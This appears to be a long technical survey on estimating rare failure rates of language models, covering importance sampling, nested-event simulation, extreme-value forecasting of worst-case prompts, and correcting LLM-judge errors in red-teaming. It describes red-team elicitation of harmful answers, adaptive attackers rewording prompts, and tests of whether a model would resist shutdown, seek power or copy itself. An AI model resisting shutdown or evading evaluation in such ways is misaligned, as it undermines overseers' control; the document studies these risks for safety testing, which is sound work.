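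On harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, with failure rates between 0.25% and 3.8%, the average weighted ensemble estimate was off by 14% to 26%, compared with 31% to 129% for Angell and colleagues' method. But at the two higher failure rates, drawing 1,024 samples directly would have been at least as precise as weighted ensemble sampling with the same number of samples, so neither method is necessary at those rates.

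### Varying the prompt

When a failure depends on a rare prompt, the tester has to oversample such prompts. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a version of this problem simple enough to check. They removed randomness from the responses, fed random strings of tokens to models with one, two or four layers, and asked how often the model's most likely next token would be a particular target. One set of inputs began with "He screamed:" or "She screamed:", followed by random capitals and punctuation.

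Running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs gave the true probabilities, and the targets chosen had probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method was then limited to 65,536 runs, too few for direct sampling to find most of the targets even once.

Both importance sampling methods need full access to the model. The first uses the model's gradients to find which input tokens tend to raise the target's score, then draws those tokens more often at each position. It treats the positions as independent, so it can miss a target that appears only when, for example, the last two tokens match. The second takes a random walk through complete inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring changes that raise the score.

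Testers of commercial systems often see only the answers. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, show that this can be enough if the prompts have a regular structure. ("Five nines" is engineers' shorthand for 99.999% reliability.) They used school mathematics problems with slots for names, objects and numbers, and about 100,000 versions of each. They learned which versions to oversample with the cross-entropy method:

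1. Draw versions of the problem, at first with every value in a slot equally likely, and note which ones the model gets wrong.
2. For each slot, move the probabilities a tenth of the way towards the mix of values found in the failures, after correcting for any oversampling so far.
3. Repeat for ten rounds.
4. Blend the result with the original distribution, draw from the blend, and reweight.

Oversampling and reweighting works when a few values in the prompt cause most of the failures, which was often the case. On a problem about juggling balls, about 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite repeatedly failed to multiply 35 by 43.

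Failures outside the oversampled group limit the gain. Suppose a prompt feature has 20 equally likely values, one of which accounts for 80% of failures, and the tester draws that value half the time instead of 5% of the time. Failures with that value then get a weight of 0.1, and all other failures get a weight of 1.9. The tester needs slightly less than half as many prompts as without oversampling to estimate the failure rate equally precisely. If the value accounted for 98% of failures, the tester would need about one-seventh as many.

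Across problems and models, Kim and colleagues found savings from almost nothing to 156-fold. The largest was for Gemini, when they counted a failure only if 16 answers to the same problem did not produce a correct majority. With four answers, the saving on that problem was only 6%. Voting removes random errors and leaves the prompts that reliably go wrong, so the method is poorly suited to a bad response that could follow almost any prompt. The method also draws all versions equally often until it finds a first failure. At a rate of one in 100,000, ten rounds of 500 prompts would have only a 5% chance of including one.

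### Nested events

If a failure has degrees, the tester can approach it in stages. Structural engineers developed this nested-event simulation, or subset simulation, to estimate how often a structure would fail. It writes a small probability as a product of larger ones:

P(severe failure) = P(mild) × P(moderate, given mild) × P(severe, given moderate).

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, apply it to prompts that make a model write far too much or repeat itself, in a system they call RARETRAP. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium reasoning effort, they wanted to know how often a response would reach 6,000 tokens. They tried 1,000 prompts and kept the tenth with the longest responses, all at least 492 tokens. By making small random changes to those prompts, and rejecting any change that brought the response back under 492 tokens,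 they built a new set of 1,000. The longest tenth of that set reached 1,022 tokens, and the longest tenth of the next reached 2,243. In the fourth set, 23.3% reached 6,000. The estimate is therefore

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.233 = 2.33 × 10⁻⁴.

The nested estimate took 3,700 queries. Direct sampling with the same number of queries would find fewer than one failure on average, and its standard error would be larger than the failure rate. If the prompts at each stage were independent, the nested estimate would have an error of about 17%. The true error is larger because prompts descended from the same ancestor resemble one another.

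Eshra and colleagues tested ten open models and two commercial ones, Claude and GPT-5.4, using only the models' responses. But the estimated failure probability applies to an artificial population of prompts. To generate each prompt, the program draws 200 random numbers, converts them into 40 points in the space where a small open model represents its vocabulary, and picks the token nearest each point. Few users would type the resulting strings. The provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts sent to Claude.

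Changing the small model that defines the population can greatly change the estimate. Nemotron Nano 9B wrote at least 20,000 tokens for 54.5% of the prompts built from its own vocabulary and for 0.93% of those built from Qwen3-0.6B's. Eshra and colleagues therefore describe their figures as "controlled reference measures, not as estimates of deployment prevalence". They claim accuracy only in the range where they could compare the method with direct sampling. In all four combinations of model and behaviour they compared, the average estimate fell inside the direct sample's confidence interval.

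The nested-events method also needs near misses. A response of 2,000 tokens is a step towards one of 6,000, but a polite refusal may not be a step towards blackmail. If the judge gives only a yes or no, the method has no intermediate scores with which to define the nested events.

### Extrapolating from where failures are common

All the methods so far need examples of the failure before they can give an estimate above zero. Wu and Hilton also tried methods that don't. The most elaborate one splits the model's final internal state on each input into two uncorrelated parts, then combines every first part with every second part. From 65,536 inputs this could make about 4.3 billion artificial states, some of which may produce the target even if no real input did. The method assumes that uncorrelated parts are also independent, which may be false. It did better than direct sampling but usually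 worse than importance sampling. Wu and Hilton remain interested in such methods because importance sampling fails when examples are too hard to find.

A tester could also extrapolate from a related model in which the failure is common. Suppose steering a model at strengths of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 gives failure rates of 30%, 3% and 0.3%. The rate falls tenfold with each step of 0.2, so continuing the trend to zero steering gives about one in 100,000. This takes little compute and doesn't require calculating the probability of any response. But the trend may not continue below 0.5. If the unsteered model also fails in a way that steering doesn't affect, the curve would flatten and the true rate could be far higher. Extrapolating from an earlier release carries a similar risk. Calculator hacking, for example, tripled between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

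It is safer to sample at every strength down to the normal model and link the rates using the overlap between neighbouring strengths. Jake McAllister Dorman and colleagues used a similar method in 2026, with response distributions biased to different degrees towards a chosen score. Yang and colleagues tried that method on their word events. It accurately estimated the rates of moderately rare words but produced no examples of words rarer than about one in 100,000.

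The methods differ most in the access they require and in how far anyone has checked them.

| Method | What it varies | Access required | Rates tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues, steering | Responses | Model weights | About 1 in 10,000 and above | 10 to 20 times fewer samples; worse than direct sampling in one retest |
| Yang and colleagues, iterative unalignment | Responses | Model weights and training | Down to 1 in a billion | About 950 times cheaper for rare words in 50-token texts |
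| Liu and colleagues, weighted ensemble | Responses | Internal activity, for the best version | 1 in 80,000 to 3.8% | About 2 times fewer samples |
| Wu and Hilton, input search | Prompts | Model weights | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100,000 | Better than direct sampling with 65,536 runs |
| Kim and colleagues, cross-entropy | Prompts | Answers only | About 1 in 4,000 to 2.6% | 1 to 156 times fewer prompts |
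| Eshra and colleagues, nested events | Prompts | Answers only | About 1 in 4,000 and above | 3,700 queries for the rarest events |

The two methods that estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion did this for particular tokens written by small models. Nobody has checked an estimate that small for a harmful response. Rare failures in long sessions would be even harder to estimate. If the probability a proposal gives each token differs from the real model's by 0.1%, always in the same direction, the weight changes 22,000-fold over 10,000 tokens, and an agent's reasoning and tool calls can easily reach that length.

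### Failures the proposal misses

The main danger of importance sampling is that an estimate can be much too low and still look precise. Suppose a model fails once in 10,000 responses, and half of those failures are plain instructions and half are instructions hidden in computer code. A tester builds a proposal from examples of plain instructions. Responses drawn from this proposal fail 20% of the time, but only one in 5,000 is the code version.

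A sample of 400 has a 92% chance of containing no code failures. The tester then sees about 80 failures with nearly equal weights and reports a rate of one in 20,000 with a standard error of 10%, although the true rate is twice as high. The other 8% of samples contain at least one code failure, usually just one, with a weight 1,000 times that of the other failures, and the estimate jumps to almost seven times the true rate. The method is correct on average, but its estimate is too low in almost every run. Achieving a true standard error of 10% would take about 125,000 responses, and no sample would be large enough if the proposal never produced code failures.

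The usual check, effective sample size, can't detect this. It equals (Σw)²/Σw², where w are the weights, and falls when a few weights dominate. In the example, it would look excellent because the sample is missing exactly the failures with large weights. Yang and colleagues use effective sample size to guide training, but they warn that observed weights can't show that a proposal covers failures nobody has seen.

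Liu and colleagues tested how changing the definition of a failure after sampling affects the estimate. They built each proposal to find very toxic stories, then reused its samples to estimate the rate of a wider class that included milder ones. Direct sampling gave a rate of 2.89 × 10⁻⁴ for the wider class. Samples from Angell and colleagues' method gave 1.21 × 10⁻⁴, which is 58% too low, and another method with a learned proposal was 61% too low. Weighted ensemble sampling, which draws only from the original model, was within about 2% of the direct estimate when it used internal activity to form the groups. A developer who revises the judge's instructions should therefore build a new proposal instead of rescoring the old samples.

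Very small estimates deserve particular suspicion. For a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, Angell and colleagues estimated the probability of a harmful response at 5 × 10⁻¹² for Phi-4 and exactly zero for Qwen2.5-7B. When they reworded the request, the estimate for Qwen rose to 14%. The wording may matter that much, but an estimate of zero only means that the sample contained no failure with a measurable weight. A tiny estimate may mean that the proposal found strange failures the model would almost never write and missed more natural ones.

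Kim and colleagues blend the proposal with the original distribution, which prevents extreme weights. If a tenth of the prompts come from the original distribution, no weight can exceed ten. But blending doesn't make it any easier to find a kind of failure that the proposal misses. Suppose such a failure occurs once in 100,000 prompts under the original distribution. Only the tenth of prompts drawn from that distribution can reveal it, so the tester needs about three million draws for a 95% chance of seeing it, compared with about 300,000 for direct sampling.

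Testers can better check an estimate by repeating it with several proposal distributions built in different ways. If a steered model and a retrained one give very different estimates, at least one estimate is wrong. Agreement is less informative, since both models may have been built from the same examples and miss the same failures. Testers can also try a proposal on a more common failure whose rate they can measure directly, although success there doesn't show that it will find every way a rarer failure can happen.

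### Lower bounds on the risk

Even with a poor proposal, the reweighted estimate gives a lower limit on the true failure rate. The estimate is never negative and its average is at most the true rate, so by Markov's inequality it reaches 20 times the true rate at most 5% of the time. If a tester fixes the proposal in advance and gets an estimate of one in 10,000, the true rate is at least one in 200,000 with 95% confidence, whatever the proposal missed. There is no similar upper limit, because the missed failures could have any probability.

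Nazeri and colleagues obtain lower bounds without any sampling error. They treat the possible responses to a prompt as a tree, with a branch for every token the model could write next. They assume that a response with a harmful opening remains harmful whatever follows. So when the judge flags an opening, they count its whole probability as harmful, and the search can stop there. If a search finds two separate harmful openings with probabilities of 3 × 10⁻⁶ and 1 × 10⁻⁶, the model's elicitation probability for that prompt is at least 4 × 10⁻⁶.

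The estimate has to use only the opening of each response, because adding up the probabilities of complete responses would give a negligible total. A 100-token response in which each token has a probability of one half, for example, has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹.

The tree has too many branches to search completely, so Nazeri and colleagues decide where to look using a direction in the model's internal activity, similar to Angell and colleagues'. A bad direction makes the search less productive, but the bound is still valid because it uses the original model's exact probabilities. They call the bound sound, meaning that it can't exceed the true value, but this holds only relative to the judge's verdicts. The bound may be too high if the judge wrongly flags a harmless opening, or if a later sentence would have made a flagged opening harmless.

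A developer can use a sound lower bound on the rate of harmful responses to reject a model, but not to approve one. If the limit for a certain request is one harmful response in a million, a lower bound of four in a million proves that the model exceeds it. Nazeri and colleagues found a lower bound of 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ for Phi-4 giving instructions on explosives. That is far below one in a million, but a search that stopped too early could give the same bound for a model that answers the request once in a thousand tries.

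## Forecasting from a small test to a large deployment

Oversampling works only if the tester knows how to make a failure more common. Jones and colleagues instead draw a modest number of prompts at random and measure how close each one comes to causing a failure, so the test need not produce any failures. They then use the closest prompts to forecast how the worst prompt in a much larger deployment will behave.

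### Extending a line

The forecast takes four steps.

1. The tester draws between 100 and 1,000 prompts from the population that deployment will draw from, and measures each prompt's elicitation probability p.
2. The tester converts each probability into an elicitation score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. A higher probability gives a higher score.
3. The tester takes the ten highest scores and pairs each with the share of prompts that score at least as high. In a test of 1,000 prompts, the highest score has a share of about one in 1,000, and the tenth highest about one in 100.
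4. The tester fits a straight line, log(share) = aψ + b, to those ten points and extends it to smaller shares. The score at a share of 1/n is the forecast for the worst of n prompts, and p = exp(−exp(−ψ)) turns it back into a probability.

Suppose the top 1% of prompts starts at an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the top 0.1% starts at 10⁻⁴. Moving from one prompt in 100 to one in 1,000 shrinks the size of the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If the line is straight, every further tenfold step also shrinks it by a third.

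| Share of prompts | Score ψ | Elicitation probability | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.63 | 0.000001 | measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | −2.22 | 0.0001 | measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1.81 | 0.002 | forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | −1.41 | 0.017 | forecast |
| 1 in a million | −1.00 | 0.065 | forecast |

The worst prompt in the test fails about once in 10,000 responses, but the worst of 100,000 prompts is forecast to fail about once in 60.

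The forecast is sensitive to small changes in the data. If the top 0.1% started at 10⁻⁵ instead, the forecast for one prompt in 100,000 would be 0.0003. If it started at 10⁻³, it would be 0.18, more than 500 times as high. Fitting ten points instead of two makes the line steadier, but all ten still come from one small sample.

### Why the line might be straight

The method comes from extreme-value theory, the study of the largest values in a sample. Hydrologists use it to estimate the height of a once-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Its central theorem is that as the number of independent draws grows, the distribution of their maximum, suitably rescaled, can converge to only three families, if it converges at all. One of them, the Gumbel family, covers cases where high values become rarer at a roughly exponential rate.

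In an exponential tail, each fixed increase in the score cuts the share of prompts above that score by the same factor. In the example, each increase of 0.41 cuts the share to a tenth. The logarithm of the share plotted against the score is therefore a straight line.

The theorem doesn't determine which of the three families applies. Jones and colleagues expect the Gumbel family because of an analogy with training. As developers use more computation for training, a model's loss, which is the average of −log p for the correct text, tends to fall as a power of the computation. Drawing more prompts and keeping the worst is also a kind of optimisation, so −log p for the worst prompt may fall as a power of the number of prompts. The score uses two logarithms because the second turns that power law into a straight line.

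This is a good reason to try a line, but it doesn't prove the line will fit. Even within the Gumbel family, the plots for some tails straighten only gradually. If the scores follow a bell curve, for example, the plot is still curved at any sample size a tester could realistically use.

### Three measures of deployment risk

The same line gives forecasts of three different quantities.

**Worst-query risk** is the highest elicitation probability among the n prompts in a deployment. In the example, it is about 0.017 for 100,000 prompts. This risk matters most if someone might find the worst prompt and reuse it. Sending that prompt 200 times would give a 97% chance of at least one failure.

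**Behaviour frequency** is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. To forecast it, the tester uses the line in reverse, starting with a score and finding the corresponding share of prompts. In the example, about one prompt in 2.6 million would elicit the behaviour more than 10% of the time.

**Aggregate risk** is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of the n prompts once:

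1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

Averaging the elicitation probability along the example's line gives a failure rate of about 1.3 in a million. The aggregate risk is then about 12% for 100,000 prompts and 73% for a million, even though the worst of a million prompts would probably fail only about 6.5% of the time. More than 90% of the expected failures come from the top 0.1% of prompts, and a test of 1,000 prompts contains about one of those, so the forecast depends almost entirely on the extended part of the line.

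### Tests on dangerous substances

Jones and colleagues first tested the method on requests for information about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. For each substance, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 prompts designed to extract a particular piece of information. The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models.

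Measuring so many elicitation probabilities by repeated sampling would have taken a lot of compute. In most of the experiments, the researchers instead calculated the exact probability that the model would write one fixed sentence containing the information. This takes a single pass through the model, but it leaves out every other way of giving the same answer.

The researchers split the prompts into small tests of 100 to 1,000 and separate simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000. For comparison, they made forecasts from a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to the scores of all the test prompts, so the many ordinary prompts influence its forecasts more than the few most dangerous ones.

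The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means that the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| Quantity | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The line did better on all three measures, but an average error of 1.7 still means being off by a factor of about 50. The error in worst-query risk fell from about 2.0 with 100 test prompts to 1.3 with 1,000. The line gave underestimates 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. Having fewer underestimates is an advantage in safety testing because a forecast that is too low can lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

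Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. If this covers the same forecasts as the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, the other 28% must have missed by an average factor of at least 2,500. Many of the probabilities were so small that these misses made little absolute difference, and the average absolute error was below 0.02. But misses that large matter to a developer who needs to know whether a failure happens once in a million responses or once in a billion.

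Jones and colleagues also report that 86% of forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 were correct to within a factor of ten. The 72% figure is lower because it also covers much smaller tests, which gave worse forecasts. The 86% applies to only one combination of test and deployment size, and a pool of 100,000 prompts is only large enough for one such split. Even in this favourable case, about one forecast in seven was off by more than a factor of ten.

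A smaller experiment used repeated sampling to measure whether Claude 3.5 Haiku gave useful information, however it was worded. The researchers sampled at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 prompts and forecast the worst-query risk for deployments of up to 10,000 queries. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. When the deployment included a prompt with an elicitation probability above 0.5 but the test did not, the forecast was also above 0.5 in 75% of cases.

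These results are encouraging because the measure is closer to real harm. But 100 responses are too few to distinguish a probability of one in 10,000 from zero, so the experiment mostly concerned failures that were already fairly common. Importance sampling could make it possible to measure the rarer ones with fewer responses.

### Misaligned actions and the choice of red-teamer

The method can also forecast failures that no user is trying to cause. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, then gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions under each one. The questions tested whether the model would seek power, resist shutdown, or copy itself or important information elsewhere. In one, the model had to choose between accepting a temporary shutdown for necessary updates and resisting it. The elicitation probability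 was the probability that the model would choose the misaligned answer.

The average absolute error in worst-query risk was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. The advantage was smaller on questions for which no system prompt in the test had pushed the probability above 0.5, with errors of 0.14 and 0.18. These are the questions for which a forecast would be most useful. When the researchers combined the answers to ten questions into one score, the two methods did about equally well. A model's answer to a question about shutdown is also weak evidence of what it would do as an agent with access to real systems.

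Red-teamers can use the forecasts to decide how to spend a budget. Suppose one model writes better attack prompts but costs ten times as much to run, so the same money buys either 5,000 of its prompts or 50,000 from a cheaper model. The red-teamer tries a small batch from each, extends the first model's line to 5,000 prompts and the second's to 50,000, and chooses the model with the higher forecast.

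Jones and colleagues used forecasts to choose between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku in 223 combinations of budget, price and test size. The forecasts were right 63% of the time. Always choosing the model that was better in more of the combinations would have been right 54% of the time. When the two models' results differed by more than a factor of 100, and the choice therefore mattered most, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

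### New wordings of old requests

Angell and colleagues made forecasts without fitting a line. They used importance sampling to estimate the elicitation probabilities of the 7,725 paraphrases from their rewording experiment, and randomly assigned 30% to a test and 70% to a simulated deployment. If F(τ) is the share of test prompts with an elicitation probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is

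1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

If 1% of the test prompts exceed the threshold, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 new prompts will. The forecasts closely matched the results in the simulated deployment.

This test improves on the fixed sentences of Jones and colleagues by measuring the probability of any response that the judge considers harmful. But the forecasting problem is easier, because the deployment was only a little over twice the size of the test and, with 25 paraphrases of each request, practically every request in the deployment had also appeared in the test with different wording. The formula also can't forecast anything worse than the worst prompt in the test, since F(τ) is then 1 and the predicted chance is zero. A tester who wants to forecast further ahead still has to extrapolate, but could fit the line to these better estimates.

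### When the forecast fails

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, identify two assumptions behind extrapolating the line. The tail has to stay straight up to the size of the deployment, and the test has to include the kinds of prompt that will score highest in deployment.

The first assumption can fail because the test is too small to reach the straight part of the tail. The ten highest scores in a test of 100 prompts come from the top 10%, which may follow a different curve from the top 0.001%. A larger test does not always help. Schwarzer and Niekum forecast the highest probability, across all the WildChat prompts in a deployment ten times the size of the test, that a small Qwen model would begin its response with an offensive word. On average, the forecasts were too low with 1,000 test prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and much too high with 25,000.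 One possible reason is that the scores approach a maximum and the line extends past it.

Forecasts are uncertain even when the tail is perfectly straight, because the highest scores vary from sample to sample. They also tend to be too high, because the method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a one-in-1,000 event, while the chance of a score that high, averaged on a logarithmic scale, is closer to one in 1,800. This bias may partly explain why only 34% of the worst-query forecasts were underestimates.

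The second assumption fails when a separate, rare mechanism causes the worst failures. Suppose one prompt in 50,000 contains a trigger that makes the model fail every time, and the other prompts follow the line in the example. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 98% chance of containing no trigger. In that case, the ten highest scores could lie on a perfect line with no sign of the trigger, and the tester would forecast a worst-query risk of about 0.017 for 100,000 prompts. But a deployment of that size has an 86% chance of containing at least one trigger, which would make the true worst-query risk 1.

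Large underestimates also happen with prompts that nobody designed to defeat the forecast. Schwarzer and Niekum tested 11 open models on WildChat prompts marked as toxic, again measuring the probability that a response begins with an offensive word. With 44 test prompts, the typical forecast was too low for every model at some deployment size. At each model's worst size, the true value was 5 to 246 times the forecast, depending on the model. Forecasts were not clearly better for larger models. A test of 44 prompts is very small, and an offensive first word is a crude measure of harm, so the ratios may be different in a larger safety test.

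A forecast can also fail because the deployed prompts come from a different population than the test prompts. Real traffic changes from week to week, and even a change too small to affect the average can determine the worst case. If a new product feature makes one prompt in 50,000 dangerous, the old and new traffic will look almost identical by most measures, but a deployment of 100,000 prompts will contain about two dangerous ones. In an experiment where a model had to keep a password secret, Schwarzer and Niekum drew the test prompts only from the mildest kind of attack and the deployment prompts from the others, and the squared forecast error more than quadrupled.

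Forecasts can also fail when users adapt their prompts. Jones and colleagues assume that attackers draw prompts independently from a fixed population, but a real attacker can reword a promising prompt, keep whatever works and share it with others. The deployment then contains many more dangerous prompts than a random sample of the same size would. Since an ordinary paraphrase can change an elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude, a deliberate search could find prompts with probabilities well above the forecast after a few attempts.

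All these problems get worse as the forecast extends further. Jones and colleagues simulated deployments at most 1,000 times the size of the test. The ten highest scores in a test of 1,000 prompts span only one factor of ten, and a day of ChatGPT traffic is more than six factors of ten beyond the end of that range. In the example, the line gives a worst-query risk of about 0.5 for 2.5 billion prompts. Jones and colleagues nevertheless suggest that reaching billions of prompts requires only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot, but no one has tested whether a forecast that long is accurate.

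A tester can check part of the forecast before release. With 10,000 prompts, for example, the tester can fit the line to a random 1,000 and compare its predictions with the highest scores among the other 9,000. This would reveal a bend in the tail within that range, but not a mechanism absent from all 10,000 prompts. After release, the developer can keep measuring elicitation probabilities on real traffic and update the line, as Jones and colleagues propose.

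Schwarzer and Niekum try to make the model itself more predictable. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test and a large deployment, then train the model to reduce the error of the forecast from one to the other. In the password experiment, this cut the squared error by a factor of about 60 and also made leaks much less likely. On the toxic WildChat prompts, the first attempts left the models answering ordinary questions mostly with asterisks. A gentler version left the model's ordinary answers almost unchanged and cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters. The training prompts included the same rare kinds of prompt as the final test, and a developer can't train this way against a kind of failure missing from the training prompts.

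## Scoring the responses and reporting the result

Every estimate of a failure rate depends on the judge. When failures are rare, even an accurate judge produces mostly false alarms.

Suppose a model fails once in 100,000 responses. The judge catches 90% of real failures (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 0.1% of safe responses (its false-positive rate). On average, a test of a million responses would give these results:

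| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Safe responses | 1,000 | 998,990 | 999,990 |

Only nine of the 1,009 flagged responses are real failures. A tester who used the share of responses that were flagged as the failure rate would report about one in 1,000, which is a hundred times too high. A larger test would not help, because false alarms grow in proportion to the number of responses.

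Pinterest uses a language model as a judge to estimate how often its users see posts that break its rules. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) calculate that if 0.1% of content breaks a rule and the false-positive rate is also 0.1%, about half of the flagged items are false alarms. They therefore tune the judge's instructions mainly to reduce false positives, while keeping its sensitivity acceptable. The share of false alarms can be much higher. In *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues (2026) report that the judges at MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, raised 4,002 flags on a set of synthetic test cases, of which only 24 were real failures.

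### Correcting for known errors

Write θ for the true failure rate, s for the judge's sensitivity and f for its false-positive rate. The judge will on average flag a share sθ + f(1 − θ) of the responses. Solving for θ gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening, and that *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) applies to failure rates:

θ = (flagged rate − f)/(s − f).

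In the example, this is (0.00100899 − 0.001)/(0.9 − 0.001), or one in 100,000, which is correct.

The correction works this well only because the example uses averages. In a real test, the number of flagged responses varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 32, and only nine of them are real failures. Even if the tester knows both error rates exactly, the standard error of the corrected estimate is 3.5 times the true rate, and the estimate is negative nearly 40% of the time.

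The tester won't know the error rates exactly. If the false-positive rate is really 0.11% and the tester believes it is 0.1%, the corrected estimate is 12 times too high. If it is really 0.09%, the estimate is negative. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include this uncertainty in the variance of the estimate, which for failure rates is approximately

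[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² s(1 − s)/m₁]/(s − f)².

p is the share of the n test responses that the judge flagged. People have also labelled m₀ safe responses and m₁ failures to measure the judge's errors. When failures are rare, θ² is tiny, so uncertainty about the sensitivity hardly matters, but uncertainty about the false-positive rate counts almost in full. With 10,000 labelled safe responses, uncertainty about the false-positive rate alone gives a standard error 35 times the true rate. Reducing that error to the size of the true rate would take about 12 million labelled safe responses.

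The correction is also unstable when the judge is poor, because its variance grows as 1/(s − f)². Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, adds that a judge's errors can depend on which model wrote the answers. On a set of biology questions, one judge had an s − f of 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. Using the same error rates for both models on these questions favoured the wrong model with high confidence.

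A judge's error rates can differ greatly from one set of responses to another. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, from the industry group MLCommons, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) report that the judge missed 16.4% of the violations in a set of responses that people had labelled, and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. A judge with those error rates would flag at least 37.9% of any large set of responses, but this one flagged only 18.65% on the benchmark's attacks. Correcting for those error rates would give a failure rate of −42%. The measured error rates therefore can't apply to the benchmark as a whole, perhaps because the labelled responses were harder to judge. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the benchmark's absolute rates as precise.

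### Two-stage review

In the example, it is much better to have people read all 1,009 flagged responses. If they make no mistakes, they will confirm nine failures. Dividing nine by the sensitivity of 0.9 gives an estimate of ten failures in the million, with a 95% interval from about 5 to 19. This is better because the readers remove the false alarms, so the tester doesn't have to subtract an uncertain estimate of their number.

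If there are too many flags to read, a second automated stage can reduce them. MagicSchool's judges now run up to five times on the same response and raise an alert only if every run finds a failure. Rohlfs and colleagues also chose a judge model for each kind of failure and told the judges to flag only clear cases. On the synthetic test cases, the share of flags that were real failures rose from 0.6% to 49%. The new system still caught all 570 failures in a separate set, but these were deliberately obvious, so the result doesn't show that it catches subtle ones. Requiring every stage to agree can only lower sensitivity. For example, two stages that each catch 90% of failures independently catch 81% together.

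People also need to read a random sample of the unflagged responses, because the flagged ones can't show what the judge missed. *Redteaming Leading Arabic LLMs with ASAS* (2026) found that GPT-4o, a common choice of judge, caught only about 22% of unsafe responses in Arabic. At that sensitivity, nine confirmed failures would imply about 41 in total instead of ten.

Checking a small sample of the responses the judge didn't flag can show that it misses a common kind of failure, but can't measure rare misses. If people read 3,000 unflagged responses from the million and find no failures, up to 0.1% of the rest, or about 1,000 responses, could still be failures. Lowering that limit to ten responses would mean reading about 300,000. Testers therefore also need to run the judge on known failures in each language and kind of task, although these may be easier to recognise than unknown ones.

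### What counts as a successful attack

Judges also disagree because they define failure differently. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Many of the others took theirs from an earlier dataset, classifier or set of judge instructions.

The researchers then gave eight judges the same 1,040 responses from two Llama models under attack. One researcher had labelled 48 of them as successful attacks.

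| Judge | Success rate, Llama-2 | Success rate, Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 3.5% | 7.7% |

Llama-3 could appear to be the safer model when scored with the HarmBench classifier and the less safe one when scored with the moderation tool, but the human labels show little difference between the two models. The classifier missed many responses to requests for misinformation, while the moderation tool flagged refusals that mentioned bombs.

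Other disagreements are about what counts as harm. Wan and colleagues give the example of a model that responds to a request for fake news with an obvious joke about a pizza-powered Tesla. A judge that only looks for refusals counts this as a successful attack, but a person may decide that the joke couldn't plausibly hurt anyone. The success rate also depends on the scoring rule. When one judge rated harm from 1 to 5, counting every score of at least 3 as a success gave a rate of 4.6%, while counting only 5s gave 1.3%.

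These results also suggest that a false-positive rate of 0.1% is optimistic for red-teaming. The most conservative of the eight judges wrongly flagged 0.6% of the unsuccessful attacks and missed 21 of the 48 successful ones. However, ordinary conversations are probably easier to judge than responses to attacks.

### When success rates can be compared

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) sets two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare, and each test must measure its quantity accurately.

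One published comparison that fails the first condition reported an 89% success rate for a new attack and 31% for an older one. The new attack had 392 tries at each request, with the best one counted, while the older attack had a single try. If a request gets a harmful response 1% of the time, 392 tries have a 98% chance of producing at least one. Chouldechova and colleagues also showed how much repetition can achieve without any attack. They sampled 50 responses from Llama 2 7B to each of 160 plain requests at a high temperature, and for 83% of the requests, the judge considered at least one response harmful. Some of those supposedly harmful requests were innocuous, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps, so complying with them was hardly a safety failure.

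The second condition can fail even when two tests use the same judge. Suppose two systems each comply with half of all harmful requests, and the judge is right about 80% of each system's responses. If most of its errors on the first system are missed failures and most of its errors on the second are false alarms, the measured compliance rates could be 46% and 60%. Testers should therefore report the judge's errors separately for each system.

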